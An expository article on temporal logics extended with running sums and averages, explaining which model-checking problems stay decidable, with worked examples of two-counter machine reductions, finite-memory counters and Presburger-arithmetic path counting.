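# Temporal logics with sums and averages: which long-run properties can be checked automatically

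## Temporal operators, accumulated values and undecidability

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how events must follow one another in time. Computer scientists use it to specify requirements for programs, circuits and communication protocols: every request eventually gets an answer, two trains never occupy the same stretch of track, an alarm stays on until somebody resets it. Amir Pnueli proposed it for verifying programs in 1977. It has succeeded in practice in large part because a computer can always determine whether a system with finitely many states meets a specification written in one of the standard temporal logics.

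The standard logics describe the order of events but cannot add up amounts. Yet many requirements are about amounts: a battery must never run empty, 95 per cent of all outputs so far must be correct, or the long-run average cost must stay below 5. In *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) asked which temporal logics can include such sums and averages and still be checked by an algorithm. They found an algorithm for some logics and proved that none exists for others, including the most widely used ones.

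### Models, runs and operators

The systems are finite graphs called quantitative Kripke structures. Each state is labelled with the truth values of some propositions and with some numbers. Arrows lead from each state to its possible successors, and every state has at least one successor. A run is an infinite path through the graph from its initial state.

A battery-powered sensor with three states can serve as an example. In "charge" it is awake and gains 3 units of energy. In "send" it is awake, transmits and loses 5. In "sleep" it is not awake and gains 1. From "charge" it can go to "send" or "sleep", from "send" it returns to "charge", and once in "sleep" it stays there. (The numbers come from a small structure that Boker and colleagues draw; the sensor is only an illustration.) Starting in "charge", the sensor either alternates between "charge" and "send" forever or eventually enters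 "sleep" and remains there.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single runs. It has the usual "and", "or" and "not", and four main temporal operators:

- X, "next": X sending holds if the sensor sends at the next step.
- F, "eventually": F sending holds if it sends now or at some later step.
- G, "always": G awake holds if it is awake now and at every later step.
- U, "until": awake U sending holds if the sensor does send at some step and is awake at every step before that.

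The operators can be nested. For example, G F sending holds on a run if, from every step, the sensor eventually sends, which means that it sends infinitely often. A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. The sensor does not satisfy G F sending because some of its runs end in sleep.

Branching-time logics add two path quantifiers, E for "on some run from here" and A for "on every run from here". At the start, EF sending is true of the sensor because it can go on to send, and AF sending is false because it can go straight to sleep. In CTL, the best-known of these logics, every temporal operator comes directly after an E or an A. CTL can express some properties that LTL cannot. For example, AG EF sending means that a transmission is possible from every reachable state, even if the sensor never makes one. The sensor violates this property because it can reach the sleeping state, from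 which no transmission is possible.

### Sums, averages and their limits

Let v₀, v₁, v₂, … be the values of a numeric variable v along a run. The running sum and the running average at step n are

Sum(v) = v₀ + v₁ + … + vₙ

Avg(v) = (v₀ + v₁ + … + vₙ) / (n + 1)

with n + 1 in the denominator because counting starts at 0. True/false facts can enter too, with 1 for true and 0 for false; the running average of "awake" is then the share of steps so far on which the sensor was awake.

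On the run that alternates between charging and sending, the running sums are 3, −2, 1, −4, −1, −6 and so on. The formula Sum(v) ≥ 2 is true on the first visit to "charge" and false on the second. In standard temporal logics such as CTL, whether a formula is true at a state does not depend on how the run got there, and the usual algorithms rely on this. With sums, the same state can satisfy a formula after one history and violate it after another, and there may be infinitely many histories to tell apart.

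The running averages on the same run are 3, −1, 1/3, −1, −1/5, −1, and they settle towards −1. That limit is the long-run average, also known as the mean payoff. Any run that ends up repeating a fixed loop has one, namely the mean over the loop. Other runs may have none. Take a variable whose values come in blocks of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. At the ends of the blocks the running averages are

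1/1, 1/3, 5/7, 5/15, 21/31, 21/63, …

Each block is longer than everything before it, so it drags the average a good part of the way back, and the swings never die out. The low points stay at 1/3 and the high points approach 2/3. These two numbers are the limit inferior and the limit superior of the averages:

LimInfAvg(v) = the limit, as n grows, of the infimum of Avg(v) over all steps from n on

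LimSupAvg(v) = the limit, as n grows, of the supremum of Avg(v) over all steps from n on

The choice between them can change whether a run satisfies a specification. "At least half the time, in the long run" is false of this run under the limit inferior but true under the limit superior. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026), which studies games with long-run averages, uses the limit inferior because the plain limit may not exist.

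An adversary or an optimiser can have good reason to produce such runs. *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) gives an example with a single state and two loops. The first loop is worth 9 on one scale and 1 on another, and the second is worth 1 and 9. The goal is to keep both long-run averages low, each taken as a limit inferior. Repeating any fixed pattern of the two loops leaves at least one average at 5 or more. Taking the second loop until the first average falls to 2, then the first loop until the second average falls to 2, and continuing to alternate in ever longer phases, brings both limits inferior to 2 or less.

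Long-run averages also differ from running sums in that they do not depend on any finite beginning of the run. Inserting a value of minus one million before the block sequence leaves its two limits at 1/3 and 2/3.

### Four questions, and what "undecidable" means

Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a given model satisfies a given specification. Satisfiability involves only the specification, which is satisfiable if there is at least one run on which it holds. No run satisfies the formula "G awake and F not awake", and an engineer who wrote it by mistake would want to know before checking any system against it.

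For logics of single runs, satisfiability is a special case of model checking. To show this, we build a model with one state for each combination of truth values of the facts in the formula, so three facts give eight states. Every state is a possible start and has an arrow to every state, including itself. Every sequence of combinations is then a run of the model, so the formula is satisfiable exactly if some run satisfies it. (Asking about "some run" instead of "all runs" changes little, since a formula holds on all runs exactly if its negation holds on none.) *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, 2020) uses this construction to extend a negative result about satisfiability to model checking.

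Two further questions will come up, inclusion and the existence of a winning strategy. Inclusion is the question of whether the value of one weighted automaton is at most the value of another on every word. A weighted automaton is a finite automaton that assigns each input word a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. The second question is about games on graphs, where the system chooses some of the moves and an opponent chooses the rest. The system has a winning strategy if it can make its choices so that the specification holds whatever the opponent does. *Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games are Undecidable* (2014) shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a strategy exists when the specification uses "and" and "or" to combine bounds on several long-run averages.

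Each of the four is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, one for every input. The family is decidable if a single algorithm stops with the right answer on every input, and undecidable otherwise. The standard undecidable example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in the 1930s. If a program stops, running it will confirm this, but no method can recognise every program that runs forever.

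Undecidability is a property of a whole family of problems, not of its individual members. Every program either halts or does not, and it is often easy to see which; a program without loops or backward jumps halts. Similarly, a specification language that is undecidable in general may still be checkable on the systems someone actually has. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn prove that model checking is undecidable for a small logic with a "half of the time so far" operator, and note that it becomes decidable on flat models, in which no state lies on two different loops. An undecidability theorem rules out a tool that always stops and is always right, but it allows tools that sometimes give up, and tools that always succeed on restricted languages or models.

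One of the four questions can also be decidable while another is not. *Counting CTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2012) extends CTL with constraints on how often certain facts have held along a path. If a constraint may bound the difference between two such counts, model checking takes polynomial time, but satisfiability is undecidable. The all-purpose model from above does not help here, because the truth of a branching-time formula also depends on which runs a model lacks. For example, "AG awake" is satisfiable but false in any model that contains every possible run.

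### Two counters and a test for zero

To prove a problem undecidable, one usually shows that an algorithm for it would also solve the halting problem. For that it helps to have programs of the simplest possible kind. A two-counter machine has two variables, x and y, which hold non-negative integers of any size, and a numbered list of commands. A command can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, jump to another line, halt, or test whether a counter is zero and jump accordingly. Boker and colleagues give this example:

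1. if x = 0 then go to line 5, else go to line 2
2. x := x − 1
3. y := y + 1
4. go to line 1
5. halt

Starting from x = 2 and y = 0, it runs as follows.

| Step | Line | Effect | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x is not 0, go to line 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | subtract 1 from x | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | add 1 to y | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | go to line 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | x is not 0, go to line 2 | 1 | 1 |
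| 6 | 2 | subtract 1 from x | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | add 1 to y | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | go to line 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | x is 0, go to line 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | halt | 0 | 2 |

The program has moved the contents of x into y. Starting from x = 1,000, the same five lines would take 4,002 steps, and only the test in line 1 ends the loop at the right moment.

These crude machines can compute anything a computer can, given a suitable encoding of the input. If line 3 appears twice, the program doubles x instead of moving it. If each pass subtracts 2 from x instead of 1, the program halves x, with a little care about remainders. Cutting the tape of a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, at the reading head gives two stacks of zeros and ones, and each stack can be read as a binary number. Putting a bit on a stack doubles its number and perhaps adds 1. Taking a bit off halves the number,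 and the remainder is the bit. A few counters are therefore enough to simulate a Turing machine. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two are enough, because the single number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ7ᵈ can hold four counters a, b, c and d, and multiplying or dividing it by 2, 3, 5 or 7 takes only loops like the one above. No algorithm can decide halting for two-counter machines, because it would then decide halting for all programs, which is impossible.

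A quantitative Kripke structure can reproduce nearly all of such a machine. It has one state for each line, with u = −1 in the state for line 2 and v = +1 in the state for line 3. Two extra states with u = +1 come first, to start x at 2, and all other values are 0. The running sums of u and v are then x and y. The difficulty is line 1. Two arrows leave its state, one to line 5 and one to line 2, and a run can take either one whatever the sums are, because the arrows of a finite graph cannot depend on an accumulated value. The graph therefore has runs that the program does not, such as one that goes straight to "halt" while x is still 2, and one that goes round the loop forever and takes x to −1, −2 and beyond.

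The specification has to check whether x is zero, because the graph cannot. The exit towards line 5 is marked with the fact "x should be zero" and the exit towards line 2 with "x should be positive". If the logic has a formula requiring that Sum(u) = 0 whenever the first mark appears and Sum(u) ≠ 0 whenever the second does, then every run that takes a wrong exit violates the formula. Only the machine's true run remains, and deciding whether it reaches "halt" is the halting problem. Boker and colleagues prove in this way that LTL with running sums is undecidable. Sums are not necessary for the proof. A counter is at zero exactly when the machine has increased it as often as it has decreased it, so Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn can instead use statements that two facts have occurred equally often.

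Model checking is therefore undecidable for a logic that can express zero tests on two unbounded quantities at arbitrarily many steps of a run. Adding and subtracting alone do not cause undecidability. Without zero tests, an algorithm can decide whether a machine with any number of counters can reach a given line.

### Which sums need only finite memory

Many requirements about amounts do not come close to this. Laroussinie and colleagues give the example of a cash machine that must not pay out after three mistakes. To enforce the rule, one only has to remember whether there have been 0, 1, 2 or more than 2 mistakes so far, because the exact number above 2 makes no difference.

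The same holds for any sum of non-negative integers that a specification compares with a fixed cap c. One can extend the model with a memory that takes the c + 2 values 0, 1, …, c and "over". Each step adds the new amount to the memory. If the result exceeds c, the memory switches to "over" and can stay there, because the sum can never decrease. A model with n states becomes one with at most n × (c + 2) states, each marked with whether "over" is true, and ordinary LTL is then enough. "The total never exceeds c" becomes G not over, and "If the total ever exceeds c, the system eventually shuts down" becomes G (over → F shutdown). If the amounts or the cap are fractions, one can multiply them all by a common denominator, which exists because a finite model contains only finitely many different values.

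Adding counters makes the model larger. A cap of one million takes seven digits to write down but 1,000,002 memory values to enforce, and with several caps the numbers of values multiply. One can instead put the counting into the formula and leave the model unchanged. Laroussinie and colleagues show that every formula of their logic without subtraction has an equivalent in plain CTL, though the equivalent is sometimes exponentially longer. For a single cap on a sum of counts, they check the original formula directly in polynomial time. They also point out that adding counters to the model is awkward when the property to be counted is itself temporal, such as "an alarm is possible at the next step".

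If the sum can fall as well as rise, no finite memory can enforce the requirement that it never drop below zero. Suppose a memory with N values could. Then two different numbers of opening +1 steps, k and a larger m, both at most N, must leave the memory in the same state. If m steps of −1 follow, the sum drops below zero after k opening steps but only reaches zero after m. The first case is a violation and the second is permissible, yet the memory ends in the same state in both. This argument depends on the sum having no upper bound. If the specification also requires the sum to stay at or below 100, then 101 values and "out of range" again suffice.

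The same problem arises when a specification compares two quantities that only grow. Take the requirement that a system never receive more messages than it has sent. Neither count can fall, but their difference can, and it has no upper bound. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that plain CTL cannot express this requirement. A CTL formula for it could be turned into a finite automaton that recognises exactly the sequences in which receptions never outnumber transmissions, and no finite automaton can do that because it would have to track an unbounded difference.

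Running averages belong here too, even when the quantity is never negative, because an average compares a total with the number of steps. Boker and colleagues turn every bound on an average into a bound on a sum by subtracting the bound at each step. For example, to check that at least 95 per cent of outputs so far are correct, add 0.05 for each correct output, subtract 0.95 for each wrong one, and check that the sum is at least 0.

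Model checking can be decidable even with infinite memory. To decide whether some path leads to a target state with a sum of at most k, Laroussinie and colleagues use a textbook shortest-path method. It computes the lowest sum on any path from each state to every other and detects whether the path can pass through a loop with a negative total. If it can, repeating the loop makes the sum as low as one likes, so the answer is yes. They obtain polynomial-time model checking for all constraints on a single difference of counts. Model checking becomes undecidable when they allow "and", "or" and "not" inside a constraint, so that it can restrict two differences at once, as encoding a machine with two counters requires.

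## LTL with running sums and averages

In 2011, Boker and colleagues proved that model checking is undecidable for LTL with running sums. This holds even if every number in the system is −1, 0 or 1, or if the system contains no numbers at all. It also holds for averages instead of sums. The proof requires two accumulators that can change independently and an operator that constrains every step of a run.

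### What the formulas can express

The extended logic adds one kind of atomic formula to ordinary facts such as "awake": an inequality between two linear expressions built from constants and running sums, or from constants and running averages. Examples are Sum(v) ≥ 4, Avg(v) ≥ 2½ and Sum(v) ≥ 2·Sum(u) + 5. A single inequality cannot mix Sum with Avg, but one formula can contain inequalities of both kinds. Comparisons with the current value, such as v ≥ 7, need no new syntax because v has a fixed value in each state, so an ordinary fact can mark the states where v is at least 7.

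All of these inequalities reduce to the form Sum(v) ≥ c. To compare Sum(v) with Sum(u), one gives every state a further variable with the value v − u and asks whether its sum is at least 0. Two averages taken at the same step have the same denominator, so Avg(v) ≥ Avg(u) means the same as Sum(v) ≥ Sum(u). A bound c on the average of v becomes a bound on the sum of v − c, as before. To see why, multiply by the number of steps and move everything to the left:

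Avg(v) ≥ c

exactly if v₀ + v₁ + … + vₙ ≥ c · (n + 1)

exactly if (v₀ − c) + (v₁ − c) + … + (vₙ − c) ≥ 0

The sensor that alternates between gaining 3 units of energy and losing 5 meets the requirement that its running average never fall below −1. Subtracting −1 from each value gives 4 and −4, whose running sums are 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. These sums never fall below 0, so the requirement holds at every step, although the original sums fall without limit.

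The translation also works in reverse. A sum is at least 0 exactly when the corresponding average is, because the sum is the average times n + 1, which is positive. For another bound c, one subtracts c from the variable's value at the first step, using a separate copy of the initial state if runs can return to it. So if variables may be added to the system, LTL with either Sum(v) ≥ 0 or Avg(v) ≥ 0 as its only new formula is as expressive as the full extension.

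### From program to graph

This example reuses the five-line program that moves x into y, with x starting at 1 to keep the runs short. As before, each line becomes a state, u stands for x, and v stands for y. The test in line 1 now has two more states, one for each outcome.

| State | u | v | Facts | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | +1 | 0 | | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | | 1-zero, 1-positive |
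| 1-zero | 0 | 0 | x should be zero | 5 |
| 1-positive | 0 | 0 | x should be positive | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | halted | 5 |

Only state 1 offers a choice. Call a run honest if it always takes the exit that the program would take, which here means going round the loop exactly once. Here are the honest run and a dishonest one that exits at once, with Sum(u) and Sum(v) at each step:

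| Step | Honest run | Sums | Dishonest run | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 1, 0 | start | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1-positive | 1, 0 | 1-zero | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 0 | 5 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0, 1 | 5 | 1, 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0, 1 | 5 | 1, 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0, 1 | 5 | 1, 0 |
| 7 | 1-zero | 0, 1 | 5 | 1, 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 0, 1 | 5 | 1, 0 |

The dishonest run gives itself away at step 2, where the state carries the fact "x should be zero" while Sum(u) is 1. The following condition, which we can call "match", is false at exactly such steps:

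(x should be zero → Sum(u) = 0) and (x should be positive → Sum(u) ≠ 0)

and (y should be zero → Sum(v) = 0) and (y should be positive → Sum(v) ≠ 0)

The second line has no effect here because this program never tests y, but other programs need it. Since the sums are whole numbers, Sum(u) = 0 is short for "Sum(u) ≥ 0 and not Sum(u) ≥ 1". A run's sums equal the program's counters until its first wrong choice, so that choice always violates "match".

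Every dishonest run violates the formula G (match and not halted), and the honest run satisfies it exactly if the program never halts. In the example the program halts at step 8, so no run satisfies the formula. If line 2 added 1 to x instead of subtracting 1, x would never return to zero, so the honest run would loop forever and satisfy the formula. In general, some run of the graph satisfies the formula exactly if the program runs forever, so no algorithm can always determine whether such a run exists.

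As a specification for all runs, the negation is more natural. It is equivalent to

(G match) → F halted

Written this way, the formula has the form of a common engineering specification, an assumption about the environment followed by a guarantee. For a plant with two stores and sensors that report whether each store is empty, it requires the plant to shut down eventually, provided that the sensors are always right.

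The formula is also the same for every program, and only the graph changes. A program with n lines gives a graph with at most 3n states. So no algorithm can check this one LTL formula on all finite systems. Limiting the length or nesting of specifications would not help, and neither would limiting the size of the numbers, since all values are already −1, 0 or 1.

### Which operators cause it

The proof needs only one temporal operator, with no others nested inside it. In branching-time notation, the program runs forever exactly if the graph satisfies EG (match and not halted). It halts exactly if the graph satisfies E (match U halted), meaning that on some run, the choices match the sums until the program halts. Boker and colleagues conclude that model checking is undecidable for every logic that combines running sums with EG or EU, including CTL. The result also covers AF, because every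 AF formula is the negation of an EG formula.

EF is absent because it puts no condition on the steps along the way. A formula with a single EF can require that the program halts with the right sums, but not that every zero test before then was correct. Nesting EF operators adds checkpoints, but only as many as the formula has operators, and a program may perform any number of zero tests before it halts.

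Two requirements about the same account can lead to different kinds of question. "The balance is never negative" is AG (Sum(v) ≥ 0). Refuting it means finding a finite path that ends with a negative total, which is an EF question. "On every run the balance eventually recovers" is AF (Sum(v) ≥ 0). Refuting it means finding an infinite run on which the balance is negative at every step, which is an EG question, the form the proof uses. Questions of this form can still be checked automatically when there is only one balance, as the results on single counters below imply. But if a specification language allows this form together with "and", "or" and "not" over two or more balances, its formulas can express "match", and a tool for the language will sometimes have to give up or run forever.

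### Systems without numbers

Boker and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even if the system contains no numbers and the specification can refer only to how often a fact has been true. They replace the variable u by a fact p and each state by two consecutive states. The value +1 becomes "true, true", 0 becomes "true, false", and −1 becomes "false, false". After each complete pair, p has been true as often as false exactly when the original sum is 0, so the test Sum(u) = 0 becomes Avg(p) = ½. A second fact q replaces v in the same way.

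On the honest run above, the opening +1 makes p true twice. Line 1 leaves x unchanged, so p is true and then false. The average is now ¾, which is above ½, so x is positive. Line 2 adds two steps at which p is false, and the average falls to 3/6. Lines 3 and 4 and the second visit to line 1 each add one true and one false step, so the average is 6/12 when the run takes the exit for zero. The fact "x should be zero" has to be placed on the second state of its pair, because the average can't be ½ after an odd number of steps. Therefore, no complete checker can exist for a specification language that can compare two success rates with ½ at every step of a run.

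### A single accumulator

Simulating two counters requires two accumulators, and a machine with only one counter is too weak to simulate every program. In the 2014 journal version of their paper, Boker and colleagues left open whether model checking becomes decidable if the system has a single numeric variable. For running sums in LTL, an older theorem already implies that it does.

Demri and Gascon (2009), in *The Effects of Bounding Syntactic Resources on Presburger LTL*, found an algorithm that decides whether an LTL formula about an integer x is satisfiable. Besides ordinary facts, the formula may contain constraints such as x ≥ 5 or "x at the next step equals x + 3". Such a formula can describe any graph with one integer variable v. It has one fact for each state, requires exactly one to be true at each step, and lists each state's possible successors along with the amount that each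 adds to x. The integer x then equals Sum(v). An LTL formula about Sum(v) is therefore true on some run of the graph exactly if joining it to this description with "and" gives a satisfiable formula. Multiplying by a common denominator again handles fractions.

One counter is much easier to handle than two because runs with one counter can be shortened. Suppose an automaton with n states changes its counter by at most 1 per step, and the counter rises from 0 to a large value and then returns to 0. The automaton must repeat states on the way up, so the climb contains many loops that each raise the counter by a small amount. The descent likewise contains many loops that lower it. If the climb is high enough, at least e of the upward loops add the same amount d, and at least d of the downward loops subtract the same amount e. Cutting out e of these upward loops and d of these downward loops removes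 d·e from both the climb and the descent, so the counter still ends at 0. Demri and Gascon, who adapt this argument from earlier work, conclude that the counter never needs to exceed n³ + n². An algorithm then has only finitely many configurations to search. The method fails with a second counter because loops that cancel out for one counter usually don't cancel out for the other.

The problem that Demri and Gascon solve is PSPACE-complete, meaning it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. Ordinary LTL model checking is also PSPACE-complete, so by this coarse measure, adding a single running sum makes the problem no harder.

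Branching-time logics with one running sum can also be checked automatically. Demri and Gascon cite a 1997 result that gives an algorithm for checking programs with a stack against CTL*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL, even when formulas may state conditions on the stack that a finite automaton can recognise. This covers a running sum because a stack can store it as a pile of plus signs or of minus signs, and a finite automaton can recognise whether it is "at least c". In *Model Checking Succinct and Parametric One-Counter Automata*, Göller, Haase and colleagues study automata with one counter whose steps can add or subtract large numbers written in binary. LTL model checking remains PSPACE-complete for these automata, but CTL model checking is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with exponential memory. If the counter changes by at most 1 per step, CTL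 model checking is also in PSPACE. In *Synchronized CTL over One-Counter Automata*, Almagor, Assa and Boker (2023) show that an algorithm still exists when CTL is extended with operators that compare different runs, as in "p eventually holds on all paths at the same time".

With one counter, E (match U halted) becomes the question of whether the automaton can reach a target when some states along the way require the counter to equal a given number and others require it to differ from a given number. The exact difficulty of such reachability questions is still under study. If the target includes an exact counter value, the problem is NP-hard even without tests. For "differs from" tests, researchers previously knew only that polynomial memory (PSPACE) suffices. *Invariants for One-Counter Automata with Disequality Tests* (Chistikov, Leroux and colleagues, 2024) places the problem in the second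 level of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies between NP and PSPACE, or in the third level if "equals" tests are also allowed.

Comparing averages with more than one threshold is one of several ways to lose decidability again, or at least the proof of it, without adding a second numeric variable. A formula that compares Avg(v) with a single threshold c needs only one accumulator, for v − c, but a formula that uses both 90 and 95 per cent needs two, for v − 0.9 and v − 0.95. Boker and colleagues therefore point out that sums and averages are no longer interchangeable when only one variable is available. The two accumulators are not independent, since the gap between them widens by 0.05 at each step. Neither Demri and Gascon's algorithm nor the reduction from two-counter machines covers this case as it stands.

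Model checking can also become undecidable when formulas have memory. Freeze LTL extends LTL with the ability to store the current value of a counter and compare it with later values, as in "at every step, the current balance will occur again at some later step". *Model checking memoryful linear-time logics over one-counter automata* (2008) proves that model checking is undecidable for this logic on automata with a single counter, even if the formula can store only one value at a time and uses no temporal operators besides "next" and "eventually". *Model Checking Flat Freeze LTL on One-Counter Automata* (Lechner, Mayr and colleagues, 2016) proves that model checking is decidable for the flat fragment, which roughly contains the formulas that store only a bounded number of values along a run.

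It also matters that a sum changes by amounts fixed in advance. Demri and Gascon prove that one integer x is enough for undecidability if x can jump to any value from one step to the next and formulas can compare x with its value two steps later. In their proof, x alternates between c₁ and c₁ + c₂ + 1, so a single sequence of numbers encodes the values c₁ and c₂ of two counters.

### "Eventually always" and "always eventually"

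In both versions of their paper, Boker and colleagues could not determine whether a logic with the operators EFG and EGF remains decidable when it includes running sums. EFG φ means that on some run φ holds at every step from some point on, and EGF φ means that on some run φ holds at infinitely many steps.

Their reduction does not carry over directly to either operator. Under EGF, "match" would have to hold at infinitely many steps but could fail at all the others. Under EFG, a run could start with any finite number of wrong choices and so reach sums that the program would never produce.

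*Ramsey Quantifiers in Linear Arithmetics* (2023) shows that liveness, the question whether a run can return to a given set of configurations infinitely often, is NP-complete for several kinds of counter systems. In all of these systems, an arithmetic formula with addition but no multiplication of variables can describe which configurations are reachable from which. Quantitative Kripke structures also have this property, so the same method should decide EGF φ, at least when φ contains no further temporal operators.

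EFG ("eventually always") looks less promising. Suppose the graph begins with a few extra states in which a run can set the two sums to any non-negative values and then enter the program at any line. Suppose also that the formula requires both sums to stay non-negative and the run to have left these extra states. With these additions, EFG (match and not halted) is true exactly when the program runs forever from at least one configuration, even one it can't reach from its normal start. This is the complement of the mortality problem, which is also undecidable for two-counter machines. The argument is only a sketch, but if it is correct, EFG is undecidable, like EG.

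## Limits that must hold at every step

Running sums make model checking undecidable for any logic with EG or EU, because these operators can constrain every step of one chosen run. Boker and colleagues prove that model checking with running sums remains decidable for the EF logic, the part of CTL whose only basic temporal operators are EF ("on some run, eventually") and EX ("on some run, at the next step"). The logic can also express AG and AX using negation, because AG φ means the same as "not EF not φ", and AX φ the same as "not EX not φ".

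### Reliability and energy

Suppose a system produces one output per step and gains or uses some energy. Boker and colleagues give this requirement as an example: in every run, at every step, at least 95 per cent of the outputs so far are correct and the energy level is not negative. In the EF logic it becomes

AG (Avg(correct) ≥ 0.95 and Sum(energy) ≥ 0)

As before, the first condition amounts to a balance that gains 0.05 with each correct output, loses 0.95 with each error and must never fall below zero. Nineteen correct outputs offset one error, so the first error can come no earlier than the 20th output and the second no earlier than the 40th. An error on the first step takes the balance to −0.95 and violates the requirement, however well the system does afterwards. The limit becomes lax later, since 1,000 correct outputs with no errors bring the balance to 50, enough to allow 52 errors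 in a row.

An engineer who finds the limit too strict at the start can loosen it by subtracting a constant. For example, if the variable "one" has the value 1 in every state, Sum(correct) ≥ 0.95 · Sum(one) − 1.9 allows errors in the first two states.

The requirement covers every run, however unlikely. A model that allows an error at any step also allows one at the first step, so it fails even if errors are rare in practice. A system can pass only if its design keeps errors apart. One example is a sensor that recalibrates only after 19 good readings and gives one unusable reading each time it does.

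This particular requirement is easy to check. It holds exactly if AG (Avg(correct) ≥ 0.95) and AG (Sum(energy) ≥ 0) both hold, and refuting either one takes a single path with a single low total, which a shortest-path algorithm can find. A stronger method is necessary when several totals must meet their conditions at the same step, or when one temporal operator stands inside another. Both happen in the requirement that the system can always get back to a point where its two accounts are in order:

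AG EF (Avg(correct) ≥ 0.95 and Sum(energy) ≥ 0)

### Counting edges

The method works because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the total at the end of a finite path depends only on how often the path has used each edge of the graph. An algorithm can therefore look for a short list of whole numbers instead of searching through infinitely many paths.

To set this up, Boker and colleagues move the values from the states to the edges. Each edge carries the values of the state it leads to, and an extra edge leads from a new start state to the original one. If a path uses edge number i exactly xᵢ times, and vᵢ is the value of v on that edge, then

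Sum(v) = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

Not every list of numbers belongs to a path. A path that enters a state has to leave it again, unless it ends there. This gives one flow equation for each state:

- At the first state of the path, the edges out have one more use than the edges in.
- At the last state, the edges in have one more use than the edges out.
- At every other state, the two numbers are equal. If the path ends where it began, they are equal everywhere.

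Boker and colleagues compare these equations to Kirchhoff's laws for electric circuits. The equations are necessary but not sufficient, because a solution can also include a loop that the path never reaches. In the 2011 version of their paper, they rule out such loops by dividing the problem into segments. A segment consists of a first state, a last state and a set of edges, such that some path from the first state to the last uses all of these edges and no others. A finite graph has finitely many segments. For each one, the algorithm adds the conditions that xᵢ is at least 1 for every edge in the set and 0 for every other edge.

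Any numbers that satisfy all these conditions belong to a real path. To build it, one starts at the first state and follows edges that still have uses left until no such edge leads on. The flow equations guarantee that this happens only at the last state. If other edges still have uses left, at least one of them leaves a state on the path, because the edges of a segment are connected. A walk from that state along the leftover edges must return to it, forming a loop that one can insert into the path. Repeating this step uses every edge the required number of times.

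### Presburger arithmetic

The remaining statement is about whole numbers and involves addition but no multiplication of one unknown by another. Presburger arithmetic is the theory of such statements. Its variables stand for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its formulas combine equations between sums with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". A fixed multiple such as 3x is allowed because it is short for x + x + x. Moving terms to the other side removes minus signs, and multiplying through removes fractions. A typical true sentence is "for all x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1", which means that every number is even or odd.

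Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory is decidable. His procedure removes the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" one at a time. For example, "there is a y such that x < y and y < z" is equivalent to x + 1 < z, which no longer contains y. Similarly, "there is a y such that x = y + y" becomes "x is divisible by 2". Once all quantifiers are gone, only statements about particular numbers are left, and a computer can calculate whether they are true.

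A three-edge graph is enough to show the whole method. A trader buys one item for 2 coins and then sells one item for 1 coin at every step, taking orders even when there is nothing in stock. Negative stock stands for undelivered orders. (The graph and its numbers come from an example by Boker and colleagues, without its fourth edge; the trader is only an illustration.)

| Edge | Leads from | Leads to | Coins | Stock |
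|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | buy | −2 | +1 |
| 2 | buy | sell | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | sell | sell | +1 | −1 |

Can the trader ever be 3 coins ahead? As a formula, this is EF (Sum(coins) ≥ 3). Leaving out the empty path, which ends before the trader has done anything, there are three segments that begin at the start state:

| Last state | Edges used | Solutions | Sum(coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy | 1 | x₁ = 1 | −2 |
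| sell | 1, 2 | x₁ = x₂ = 1 | −1 |
| sell | 1, 2, 3 | x₁ = x₂ = 1, x₃ ≥ 1 | x₃ − 1 |

In the last row, the flow equations are x₁ = 1 for "start", x₁ = x₂ for "buy" and x₂ + x₃ = x₃ + 1 for "sell". The equation for "sell" puts no limit on x₃. The total is −2 + 1 + x₃, so it reaches 3 when x₃ is 4. The formula is true because these values correspond to a path that buys once and then sells five times, with totals of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3.

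Without segments, the method could give wrong answers. Suppose we ask whether the trader can be in the state "buy" with a total of 3. The numbers x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 5 satisfy all flow equations for a path that ends in "buy", and the total is −2 + 5 = 3. But with these numbers, the trader would sell five times without ever entering the state "sell". No segment has edges 1 and 3 without edge 2, so the algorithm rejects these numbers and correctly returns no.

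### Operators inside operators

Each further EF gets its own set of counting variables. Its path starts where the previous one ended, and the earlier counts remain part of all totals. One formula that Boker and colleagues translate becomes, for the trader,

EF (Sum(coins) ≥ 3 and not EF (Sum(stock) = 0))

It means that the trader can get 3 coins ahead at a point from which the stock can never be exactly zero. Let the x's count the edges up to that point and the y's count the edges after it. The formula is true if there are x's that describe a path from the start with −2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3, but no y's that describe a continuation with

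(x₁ + y₁) − (x₂ + y₂) − (x₃ + y₃) = 0

From the first part, we know that x₁ = x₂ = 1, x₃ ≥ 4, and the path ends in "sell". Only edge 3 is available from there, so y₁ and y₂ are 0. The equation reduces to x₃ + y₃ = 0, which is impossible, so the formula is true. EX works the same way, except that the new counts must add up to 1.
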